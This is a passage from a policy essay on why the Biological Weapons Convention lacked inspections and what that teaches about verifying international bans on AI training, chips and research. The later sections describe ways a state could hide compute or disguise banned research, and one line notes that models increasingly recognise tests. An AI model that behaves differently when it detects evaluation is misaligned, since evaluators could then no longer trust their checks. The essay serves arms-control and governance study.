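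The Soviet Ministry of Defence would have had two reasons to refuse inspections. It had an illegal programme to hide, and like any military it had other secrets at the same bases. If it had turned inspectors away from Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, for example, many governments would have accepted that it was only protecting ordinary military secrets.

Inspections from 1975 would still have changed what outsiders knew. Regular visits could have given the American government specific questions about several plants, not just about Sverdlovsk. It might have asked, for example, why a factory for ordinary products needed reinforced buildings. Governments could have compared the answers over the years, which would have been a much stronger basis for a complaint. But inspectors would have had to visit the right plants, and before 1989 nobody outside the Soviet Union could have given them a good list.

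### The Verification Protocol

The parties to the Convention began to consider such a system in 1991, when they asked a group of government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The group met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, from satellite monitoring to continuous inspection. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some could be useful in combination. In 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the Convention, the Verification Protocol. The group started work in January 1995.

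The Convention defines very little, which soon became a problem for the negotiators. They needed more than fifty words to define a vaccine. Russia wanted to set threshold quantities for dangerous agents. Thresholds would have given inspectors something to measure, but would also have made smaller stocks look legal. Because microbes multiply, a small stock can quickly become a large one.

In spring 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a complete compromise text that would have created a new organisation with its own inspectors. The table shows the text's main parts and how each might have affected the Soviet programme if it had been in force.

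| Part of the Protocol | What it would have done | Likely effect on the Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States would list their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants | Moscow would have had to declare institutes such as Obolensk or risk another government noticing that they were missing |
| Visits | Inspectors would visit some declared sites, chosen at random and with advance notice | Managers could have prepared, as they did in 1991, but they would have had to maintain a consistent story for years |
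| Field investigations | Inspectors would examine an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease | The United States could have asked for one at Sverdlovsk |
| Facility investigations | Inspectors would enter a suspected site if the organisation's executive council agreed | A government would first have needed evidence about a particular site, which for Biopreparat hardly existed before Pasechnik defected |

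A field investigation might have made the most difference. Meselson's team did not reach Sverdlovsk until thirteen years after the outbreak. International experts who arrived within weeks could have examined patients and tissue. They would probably have disproved the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the outbreak at once, but they probably would not have shown what the military compound was for.

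### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not accept the draft Protocol, even with changes. The government argued that the Protocol would not catch a determined cheat and might give other countries false confidence that the cheat was complying. It also said that inspections would put company secrets and American biodefence work at risk.

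Kelly's experience supports the first objection. Experts who had been told where to look could not settle whether Russia was complying, and the Protocol's inspectors would usually have known less. A routine visit that found nothing at Koltsovo could have made the Soviet denials more believable. But this argues more against treating visits as proof than against having them. The objection was also awkward coming from the United States, because Tóth had already weakened the text to meet American demands.

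The evidence of commercial damage is thinner. Russian experts visited two sites owned by Pfizer, the American drug company, in February 1994. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that Vice President Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. Kelly found the visits uncomfortable but thought them unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business. They nevertheless turned Pfizer, and later the drug companies' trade association, firmly against inspections. Kelly counts this opposition among the reasons for the American decision against a system that might have exposed a later violation.

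The third objection became easier to understand six weeks later. Rissanen, writing in the same yearbook as Kelly, recounts that the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects on 4 September. In one, officials had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed anthrax bomblet. The second was a mock germ factory, and the third was a plan to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made. The Defense Department said all three were defensive and therefore legal, but the United States had reportedly left them out of its yearly declarations.

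The projects show that the United States had real secrets to protect and that an inspector could conclude little from equipment alone. If American visitors had found a bomblet and a germ factory at a Russian institute, they would surely have reported them as evidence of a weapons programme. Some experts thought the American projects did violate the Convention.

Supporters of the Protocol replied that inspections would be worthwhile if they made cheating more difficult and expensive, even if they weren't certain to catch it. Rissanen adds that a verification system would make it harder to level unsupported accusations, because inspectors could investigate them.

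In 1986 the prospect of chemical weapons inspectors led the Politburo to plan the destruction of its biological stockpiles, though not of the rest of the programme. Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would probably have had a similar effect, leaving the Soviet Union with a smaller programme that was easier to pass off as defence. They might have had more effect if they had begun before 1975, when most of Biopreparat did not yet exist. Its planners would have had to build dozens of sites and recruit tens of thousands of people while expecting foreign inspectors. Some might have decided it was not worth the risk, although others would presumably have moved the work to closed military bases.

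This assumes that the Soviet Union would have signed a treaty with inspections, which it probably would not have done in 1972. The realistic alternative was a longer negotiation and perhaps no ban, so the drafters did not simply reject a workable inspection system.

After rejecting the Protocol, the United States proposed its own measures in November 2001. They included international investigations of suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks, but not of suspect facilities, which the European Union wanted to include. The country under investigation would have kept control of the area. In the Soviet case, the American proposal might have brought experts to Sverdlovsk, supervised by the officials who had invented the meat story, but it would not have brought any to the suspect facility in Leningrad.

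The talks collapsed at the review conference that December. Less than two hours before the scheduled end, the American delegation offered annual meetings in return for closing down the Ad Hoc Group. Other governments were furious, and the conference adjourned for a year. The United States was not the only obstacle. Rissanen notes that China, Cuba, Iran and others, which now called for new negotiations, had resisted moving to the compromise text earlier that year. War on the Rocks adds that governments had also disagreed about export controls, which some developing countries saw as a way to deny them useful technology.

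### The talks since 2022

For the next two decades the parties discussed the Convention at regular meetings but did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening the Convention, including on compliance and verification.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by developing an AI verification system that every country could trust. This was a change for the US government, which had opposed verification talks for most of the time since 2001. Trump did not explain how the system would work.

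In Iraq, UNSCOM compared purchases with declared uses, which was slow work because the records were incomplete. AI could search trade data, scientific papers and satellite images for similar mismatches on a much larger scale, which could help governments decide which sites to ask about. It would not get inspectors into those sites, and it would be weakest against a large country that makes its own equipment and keeps its records secret. Other governments would also have to trust whoever built the system. Russia already rejects most American evidence about its laboratories and is unlikely to accept the output of an American AI system.

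The working group had still not agreed on verification by August 2026, and the range of threats under discussion had grown. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must deal with threats to agriculture and materiel as well as risks from AI.

The group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the delegates that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. He also warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. If so, a future programme might need far fewer people and buildings than Biopreparat did, which would give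 inspectors less to notice.

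## When can a clear ban hold without inspections?

A ban without inspections can hold if governments have little use for what it forbids, or if a government would lose a lot if caught cheating. Some powerful people in the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, and the country had little to lose by building them, because the United States had already given up its own and was not going to rebuild them. Most other governments seem to have kept to the Convention, though scholars disagree about how much this is due to the treaty.

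Bans without inspections are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance is checked, and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. The Convention at least obliges its parties to consult one another. The study does not count how many of the agreements states kept, so it shows only that governments often accept such terms.

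### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

Enemies at war sometimes observe a limit they have never negotiated. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that each side has to guess which limit the other expects, so both look for one that is hard to miss, such as a river or a coastline. He argued that the limit must differ from the alternatives in kind, because if it differs only in degree, there are too many other places to stop.

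Schelling's main example is poison gas. The two sides in a war could in principle agree to use gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and he thought that some such limits might have been fairer than a complete ban. But a complete ban avoids the questions of how much gas is allowed, where and in what circumstances. Two enemies who can barely communicate are unlikely to arrive at the same answers to those questions.

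Schelling made the same point about nuclear weapons in a later book, *Arms and Influence* (extracted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026). If a government may use ten nuclear weapons, he asked, "Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Once it has bombed one uniquely important bridge, it will soon find a second target that seems almost as important. A complete ban also discourages small breaches, because neither side can be sure of finding another limit in time if the first one fails.

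Negotiators who have years to talk can consider numerical limits as well as a total ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their numbers of missiles in 1972, when each could count the other's silos from space. The case for a total ban is strongest where the parties have no way to check each other's numbers.

Schelling's argument explains which limit rivals are likely to choose, but not whether they will keep to it. He gave the law little credit for making them do so. In his view, the Geneva Protocol offered governments an agreement on gas that they could keep if they wanted to, "under pain of reciprocity". An army attacked with gas would know it at once and could reply in kind.

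Grunden and Tuovinen report that the Japanese army used chemical weapons in China on more than 2,000 occasions, so Schelling was wrong to write that nobody used gas in the Second World War. But the exception fits his explanation, since they also find that most states that used such weapons did not expect the victim to retaliate in kind. A secret weapons factory is harder to deter than a gas attack, because the other side may not know it exists.

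### Was the Convention a bright line?

The Convention looks like the kind of limit Schelling had in mind. It bans all biological weapons, and its parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep them. A government that fills a bomb with anthrax spores has plainly violated the ban.

The rule for the microbes is much less clear, because a state may keep them for peaceful purposes. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a legal introduction published by the United Nations, notes that the treaty gives examples of such purposes without defining the term. So the rule for anthrax bacteria is "some", which again raises Schelling's questions about how much and in what circumstances. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* calls this an "inherent ambiguity".

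The ambiguity did not mislead the people in charge of the Soviet programme, who knew they were making weapons. Anyone who knew the purpose of the work could tell that it was banned, but outsiders usually did not know its purpose.

*The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) describes a large advantage of defining biological weapons by purpose. The drafters of 1972 could not have listed organisms that nobody had yet made. Because Article I has no list, it already covers a pathogen designed with AI or built with newer gene-editing tools, if the purpose is hostile. The paper therefore favors keeping the definition, but it acknowledges two drawbacks. Intent is hard to prove, and governments can disagree about what counts as a biological weapon. When Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the Convention did not cover insects.

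Their paper was the runner-up in a competition for students and people early in their careers, according to NTI's *Introducing the Winners of the 2025 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition* (2025). The winners, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), took the opposite view in *Redefining Biological Weapons*. They argued that technology was outpacing the definition, and proposed extending it to microbes that damage materials and to biological threats that depend on computer systems. The first extension may be unnecessary, since Article I covers any microbial agent without a peaceful justification and does not specify a target. Neither paper offers a way for outsiders to determine intent.

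Bijl and colleagues propose avoiding that problem by judging how a laboratory behaves. Assessors would rate it from 1 (good) to 4 (bad) on technical risk, oversight by its managers, negligence and transparency. They could average the ratings, and a laboratory in the worst tier might face an investigation. Nobody would have to prove hostile intent, and a poor score would not be an accusation.

Averaging the scores, though, could make a secret weapons institute look better than an innocent public laboratory. Suppose the institute is disciplined and scores 3 for technical risk, 1 for oversight, 1 for negligence and 4 for transparency, an average of 2.25. A careless laboratory with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 2 would average 2.75, which is worse. These scores are invented, but the Soviet institutes were good at appearing orderly. The paper itself warns that combining safety with security can blur the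 difference between an accident and a violation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and threshold quantities that help inspectors decide where to look. The general ban stays broad, while the parties can measure amounts of the listed chemicals. Quantity thresholds would be harder to apply to microbes, because a small stock can be grown into a large one.

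### A worked example

If outsiders can sometimes detect violations, whether a ban holds depends on what happens after they detect one. A simple repeated game with invented payoffs shows how detection and punishment work together.

A state gets c for each year in which both sides comply and t for each year in which it cheats unpunished. If the agreement collapses, it gets d each year from then on. Each year that the state cheats, the other side has a chance q of detecting it. If the other side detects cheating, it has a chance r of punishing it by permanently ending the agreement. The discount factor, D, is the weight the state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Unlike in Coe and Vaynman's model, a cheating state can benefit from secret weapons for years without anyone noticing.

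A state that always complies gets a total of c/(1 − D). The total value of cheating, V, is

V = t + D[(1 − qr)V + qr × d/(1 − D)]

The cheat gets t this year. Next year it has either escaped punishment and faces the same prospects again, or it gets d for good. Solving for V and comparing it with the value of complying shows that compliance pays if

qr ≥ (1 − D)(t − c) / [D(c − d)]

On the right, t − c is the yearly temptation to cheat, and c − d is the yearly loss if the agreement collapses.

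If c = 3, t = 4, d = 1 and D = 0.9, complying forever is worth 30, cheating forever without punishment is worth 40, and a collapsed agreement is worth 10. Complying is then the better choice if qr is at least about 0.056, or one chance in eighteen each year. If detection always leads to punishment, even weak monitoring is enough. But if only one detection in ten leads to punishment, q has to be about 0.56, so the other side needs a better than even chance of detecting cheating each year.

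| Change to the example | Lowest qr at which compliance pays | Detection needed if punishment is certain | Detection needed if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 6% a year | 56% a year |
| Collapse hurts less (d = 2) | 0.11 | 11% a year | No rate is enough |
| Collapse hardly hurts (d = 2.9) | 1.11 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| Leaders care less about the future (D = 0.5) | 0.5 | 50% a year | No rate is enough |
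| The weapons are worth less than they cost (t = 2.5) | Below zero | None | None |

When d is 2.9, a side does better by cheating even if the other side is certain to detect and punish it within a year. The cheater gets 4 once and then 2.9 a year, which is worth 30.1 in all, compared with 30 from complying.

### A rival that would not rearm

The Soviet Union violated the Convention for about fourteen and a half years before Pasechnik defected. If that were the typical time to detection, q would be about 0.07. In the basic example, that would make compliance the better choice as long as detection led to punishment about 80 per cent of the time. One case cannot establish a rate, and it is debatable whether detection came in 1989 or in 1980, when the United States first accused the Soviet Union. Either way, the chance of punishment was probably the weaker part of the deterrent. The United States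 never lodged a formal complaint, even after it had an inside witness.

The value of d was a more basic problem. In most arms agreements, a country that cheats risks losing the other side's restraint. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons, regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Beard (2007), in *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes*, cites Nixon reportedly telling his staff, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." That threat might deter a germ attack, but no president would have carried it out because of a laboratory in Leningrad.

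The treaty also made it harder to respond in kind. Tuzmukhamedov reads "never in any circumstances" to mean that one party's violation does not entitle another to acquire the weapons. A government that wanted to rearm legally would have had to withdraw from the treaty and explain to the Security Council which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Soviet leaders could therefore expect to face an America without biological weapons even if other countries discovered the violation, so d was close to c in the terms of the example.

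The United States could have added other penalties for an exposed violation, such as withholding credits or refusing to sign nuclear treaties. But it wanted those treaties too, and a cheat can reasonably doubt a threat that would also hurt whoever carries it out. If better monitoring had exposed Biopreparat in, say, 1978, the American government would have faced much the same choice.

The game leaves out a good deal. Some Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating, and so would not have expected compliance to earn them c. The game also treats a state as one player with a single set of payoffs, though the biologists and generals who promoted the programme had their own interests. Beard warns that theorists have relied too heavily on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this type, in which both sides do better if both disarm. Governments that sign a disarmament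 treaty may care more about gaining an advantage over third parties than about restraining each other. This fits the American officials who valued the Convention mainly for its effect on smaller states.

### Which states kept to the ban?

The last row of the table describes a state that would gain nothing from the weapons even if nobody ever caught it. Such a state complies without inspections, and many of the Convention's parties are probably in that position. The Convention had 189 parties by August 2025, and most had never had a biological weapons programme to give up.

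*Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* (Cross and Klotz, 2021) reports Seth Carus's count of biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 2015. Carus found that fifteen countries had a programme, four probably did and four possibly did. Most of the known programmes were small and lasted only a few years. As many as eight may have been active in 1990, the highest number of the century, fifteen years after the Convention took effect.

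| State | Offensive programme | Position under the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, France, United Kingdom | Ended in the 1950s | Gave up their programmes before it existed |
| United States | Ended in 1969 | Gave up its programme before it existed |
| Soviet Union | 1928 to at least 1992 | Party from 1975; violated it from the start |
| South Africa | 1981 to 1993 | Party from 1975; violated it and later admitted this |
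| Iraq | Began as early as 1974 | Signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991 |
| North Korea | Still active, according to the US government | Party; accused of violating it |

Rissanen gives the dates for Canada, France and Britain. These dates show that the treaty could not have caused the best-known renunciations, although it may have helped make them permanent.

South Africa is the other party known to have cheated. At first, its military scientists saw no point in biological weapons. Jean de Villiers, a senior government chemist, wrote in 1970 that dry weather and strong sunlight would make them much less effective in the region. He concluded in 1977 that biological warfare was highly unlikely "except in severely limited and clandestine situations". After the Soweto uprising of 1976, the government began to want weapons for such situations. In 1981 it set up Project Coast, which supplied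 covert units with agents for assassinations and developed others for use against guerrillas in Namibia.

South Africa's Project Coast effectively ended in 1993, before American and British officials put pressure on the government, though the pressure did get them interviews with the main participants and visits to the facilities. Nelson Mandela's government later admitted the programme in papers it submitted under the Convention. Cross and Klotz count both this and the Soviet case as violations that governments dealt with through diplomacy. That description fits South Africa, where a new government had no reason to protect the old one's secrets, better than it fits Russia, whose military institutes have never opened to outsiders.

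Other violations may still be secret. In 2020 the US State Department had concerns about China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but judged that only North Korea had an offensive programme. The next year it judged that Russia had one too. Its April 2025 report listed the same four countries and also raised Chinese military research on toxins, according to The Washington Times. These are one government's judgements, and a list of suspects would miss a programme as well hidden as Biopreparat.

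### The treaty or the weapons?

Cross and Klotz think that almost all countries accept the Convention because they believe biological weapons have no military use. Such weapons are slow and hard to control, and may infect the attacker's own side. Most states that developed them wanted to be able to retaliate in kind, and nuclear weapons gave the major powers a better way to retaliate. Since 1945, only Israel, Rhodesia and South Africa are likely to have used biological weapons, all in assassinations and other small operations. A government loses little by giving up weapons it considers useless, and may earn some goodwill.

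The Geneva Protocol banned the use of both chemical and biological weapons, yet Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. Japan was the only state in that period to use biological weapons on a large scale. The ban was the same for both, so it cannot explain why armies used gas more often. Grunden and Tuovinen conclude that fear of retaliation mattered more in wartime than the legal ban did.

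A ban can even attract interest in the weapon it prohibits. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded Japan's biological weapons programme, took up the subject after reading his country's report on the Geneva Protocol. He reasoned that governments would not have bothered to prohibit germ warfare unless it had significant potential.

But "no military use" is too strong, because a weapon that is a poor choice for a nuclear power can still appeal to a government that lacks better ones. When Meselson visited the American anthrax plant at Fort Detrick in the early 1960s, his guide told him that biological weapons were "a lot cheaper than nuclear weapons". Meselson thought a rich country should therefore want them banned, because they could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Cross and Klotz themselves expect that North Korea would use biological weapons in a war with the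 South to make up for its weaker forces.

The case for the treaty starts with its effect on governments tempted to build biological weapons. Cross and Klotz, who defend the Convention, credit it with strengthening a nearly universal norm. It also gives exporting countries a legal basis for coordinating their controls on equipment through the Australia Group. These controls make a weapons programme harder for a state that has to buy its fermenters abroad, as Iraq did. Jez Littlewood, a policy analyst whom Grunden and Tuovinen cite, adds that the review conferences have produced more than 140 further understandings about what the parties should do. On this view, the Convention is the core of a larger system, and judging it only by its lack of inspectors misses most of its effect.

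Supporters can also point out that every known violator hid its programme, which suggests that open possession would have harmed them. But the Soviet Union was already hiding its biological weapons in the 1930s, when owning them was legal, which weakens this evidence.

A government that wanted the weapons, thought them useful and held back because of the treaty would be much better evidence. Neither Cross and Klotz nor Grunden and Tuovinen identify one. Such a government would have little reason to announce itself, so the lack of a known example is only weak evidence that none existed.

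The United States after 1980 is the closest example of a clear ban holding without inspections. It believed that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, and its Joint Chiefs of Staff had once argued for keeping a full capability in case that happened, but it did not restart its own programme. The main reason is probably that the weapons had little military value, which American officials had concluded before the treaty existed. But the Convention must have further weakened the case for rearming, because anyone in Washington who wanted to do so would have had to propose either breaking the treaty or publicly leaving it.

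## Which bans on AI development would be as easy to break in secret?

A ban on training the largest AI models would be much harder to break in secret than the Biological Weapons Convention was, because training one takes a building full of specialised chips, which a satellite can find. A ban on testing new ideas for training models would be easier to break in secret, because a test may take only eight chips, and no known method could find every group of eight chips in the world.

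### How writers on AI use the Soviet case

Inspections alone would not have enabled other countries to prove the Soviet violation or respond to it effectively, though writers on AI usually cite it as proof that a ban needs them. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the Convention with four other security arrangements and concluded that an agreement on AI would need robust verification. They argued that the Soviet programme escaped detection because the Convention had no checks and relied on states to report on themselves. But American agencies suspected a violation from 1980 without any inspections, and the experts who later visited Soviet institutes could not prove one. The United States achieved little even after it had an inside witness.

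Wasil and colleagues also make some factual mistakes. Most importantly, they say the Soviet Union prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that it never completed a biological warhead for one. This affects the comparison with AI because it makes the secret programme look more rewarding than it was. They also list use among the acts the Convention prohibits, though none of its articles expressly bans use. Finally, they attribute the protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 to the experts who studied verification in 1992 and 1993, but the Ad Hoc Group negotiated it.

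Supporters of international "red lines" for AI, meaning limits that no developer may cross, have cited the Convention as proof that hostile governments can agree on a ban. Critics reply that the Soviet Union broke it from the start. The Convention does show that rivals can sign a ban, but signing one is much easier than keeping it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds that no party has ever used the Convention's withdrawal clause. That is weak evidence of compliance, since the Soviet Union had no reason to leave a treaty it could break in secret.

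James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, draws a more sceptical lesson in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*. Lewis thinks calls for an international agreement on AI are premature, and that blanket bans appeal to people because they avoid "the hard work of identifying the actual specifics of risk". This criticism is fair for a ban on "dangerous AI" in general, but has less force against a ban on a particular activity. Some of these activities are much more visible than others.

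### Five possible bans

To train a model, a developer runs many chips together for weeks or months to gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Progress depends on compute (the computing power used to train or run a model), data, and algorithms, which are the methods for turning compute and data into a capable system. Researchers often measure compute in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

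| What the ban forbids | Traces an outsider could look for | Can an outsider tell it from permitted work? | Smallest hidden effort that could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training runs | Cooling equipment, power use, chip purchases | Not from outside the building | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips, depending on the limit |
| Making advanced AI chips | Huge factories that depend on a few suppliers | Mostly, by checking designs and counting output | A whole factory, at present |
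| Research on better algorithms | Very few, apart from the people involved | Only by reading code or research plans | Fewer than eight chips for about half of the advances in one study |
| Further training or heavier use of existing models | Very few | Only by seeing what the chips are computing | Tens of chips and a copy of a model |
| Superintelligence, by any method | Depends on the method | Perhaps not even the developers could | Unknown |

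The Convention is most like the last three rows, because a building does not reveal the purpose of the work inside it.

### Large training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outsiders would struggle to find a data centre with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a whole installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

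The figure of 10,000 rests mainly on one test, in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, so the true limit could be quite different. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers.

The research group Epoch AI already looks for data centres in this way. It counts a site's cooling units and fans to estimate how much power the site uses, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The biggest sites are also getting easier to spot. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

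How much this helps depends on where a ban sets its limit. Proposed limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its advertised maximum, and a cheat trains for 100 days, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

| Limit on a training run (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Power, at one kilowatt per chip | Could a satellite find the site? |
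|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | No |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | Probably |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | Yes |

A low limit gives more protection if dangerous abilities turn out to need little compute, but it is much easier to break in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise expects verification to be much easier if governments are concerned only about the most capable systems. Better algorithms make the problem worse over time by reducing the compute a given ability requires. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 290,000 chips to train today would take 2,900 in less than seven years. To keep banning that ability, a government would have to lower the limit into the range where satellites are of little use.

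These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state works hard at concealment. The state could put the chips inside a larger industrial site whose electricity use would hide theirs. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates that a cluster of 20,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts, which only a very large site could disguise. Smaller clusters would be easier to disguise, but a cheat would need more of them, and each could be discovered. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that no single method would defeat a determined government, but that ordinary intelligence work and chip tracking together could expose a secret effort.

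A data centre, like a fermenter, has both permitted and banned uses, so finding one does not prove a violation. The same chips could be running a model for customers or training a permitted one. But once inspectors are inside, their task is easier than that of the visitors to Koltsovo, because records can show the size of a training run, which does not depend on the owner's intentions.

### Chip production

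A secret chip factory is the least likely of the five violations. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They think nobody could build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret today.

Most countries would have to buy their chips from these suppliers, much as Iraq bought its growth media abroad, which left records with foreign companies. The Soviet Union made its own supplies. A country that similarly built the whole chip industry at home would be harder to check, but outsiders could still look for its large factories.

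The public record of who owns AI chips is already better than anything Western governments had on Biopreparat before 1989. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for all but about a million of the rest.

A ban on new chips would not affect those million chips. If each matched an H100 and one government had secretly gathered them all, that government could reach even the highest limit in the table in about a month. That is very unlikely, and many of the chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has tried to trace. But a production ban introduced now would still leave a large stock of chips to find, and the stock grows every year that governments wait.

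### Research and existing models

Limits on chips and training runs would slow AI development without stopping it, because better algorithms would keep getting more out of the same hardware. Some proposals would therefore restrict research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two models from 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable".

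The study does not show that eight chips are enough to build a frontier model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances help more at some scales than at others. A small secret group could produce ideas but would often need a large cluster to learn which ones worked, and another to train a model with them. A research ban would therefore be more useful if large training runs were also limited.

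Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are the only inputs that take up much space. An AI project would not need the containment laboratories, production plants or island test site that Biopreparat needed. A group could also disguise its work as safety research, much like the Soviet "closed legend", because studying why a model fails can suggest ways to make it more capable.

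Inspectors of AI research would have one advantage over those who went to Biopreparat. If they obtained the code for an experiment, they could see which method it tested, whatever the researchers said about their motives. But someone would still have to decide which methods count as banned, and Scher leaves that question open.

People would probably be the best source of evidence. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, and ranks whistleblowers and intelligence work as the most effective ways to find a secret project. The Soviet case supports this, since defectors supplied nearly all the useful evidence. But a government may have to wait a long time for a defector. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, far more than a secret AI project could need, and none of them defected until the Convention had been in force for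 more than fourteen years.

AI research may also need fewer people as AI systems take over the work. AI companies are already trying to automate the work of their own engineers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. It adds that a government unwilling to let inspectors into its military data centres might also keep them out of classified research programmes. Russia has similarly kept inspectors out of its three military biological institutes since 1992.

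A ban on further training, or on some uses of existing models, would be even harder to check. One proposed limit on further training is 10²³ operations, which about 29 H100s could reach in 100 days on the assumptions above. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, and some recent models solve harder problems when they use more compute on each answer, so a developer can gain new abilities from a model without another training run.

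Weights are also easy to copy, and Scher doubts that companies' security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. A stolen model is a little like a stolen culture of microbes, because both are small, easy to hide, and give the thief much of what the original developer had. The comparison is imperfect, since a culture needs little to multiply and every running copy of a model needs chips. But a monitor could watch only the chips it knew about, and a few dozen would be easy to miss.

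### A ban on superintelligence

The broadest proposals ban a result instead of an activity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require parties to promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce superintelligence, parties would also have to avoid activities that "materially advance" towards it.

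Like Article I of the Convention, this would cover methods that nobody has invented yet but would give outsiders nothing specific to look for.

The problem is worse for AI in one way, because developers may not know how close they are to superintelligence, whereas the people who ran the Soviet programme knew that they were making weapons. Scher notes that evaluators cannot currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and that models are getting better at recognising tests. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a model violated the ban. A broad ban therefore needs narrower rules that somebody can check, such as rules on chips or training runs. The draft treaty includes such rules, and how easy it would be to break in secret depends mostly on them.

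### Between missiles and microbes

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that frontier computing "sits uneasily between" the two technologies that Vaynman and Volpe contrasted, missiles in silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is a physical installation that needs power and cooling, but the same cluster may serve companies, scientists, spies and soldiers.

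Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask how many chips each site had, how they were connected and what they had been doing. The monitor would then also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work. Coe and Vaynman saw the same tradeoff between verification and secrecy in arms control generally.

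Daley argues that technology that lets monitors learn more from a distance, which many people hope will solve this problem, can also make spying easier. Software that is good at finding hidden training runs would also be good at combining harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data to work out a laboratory's plans. A government would have to consider what future systems might extract from the records it hands over today, so it might share less as the software improved. The other side would then be less certain about compliance and would ask for more access, which would increase the fear of espionage.

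No technical standard can settle how certain governments must be that others are obeying a ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with opponents of an agreement treating every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

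Daley gives no example of better monitoring technology causing a negotiation to fail, so the argument is a warning about what could happen. The visits of the 1990s give it some support, since Pfizer's experience turned the company against inspections, and each restriction Russia imposed made the visitors more suspicious. But governments have often accepted the risk of espionage when they wanted an agreement enough.

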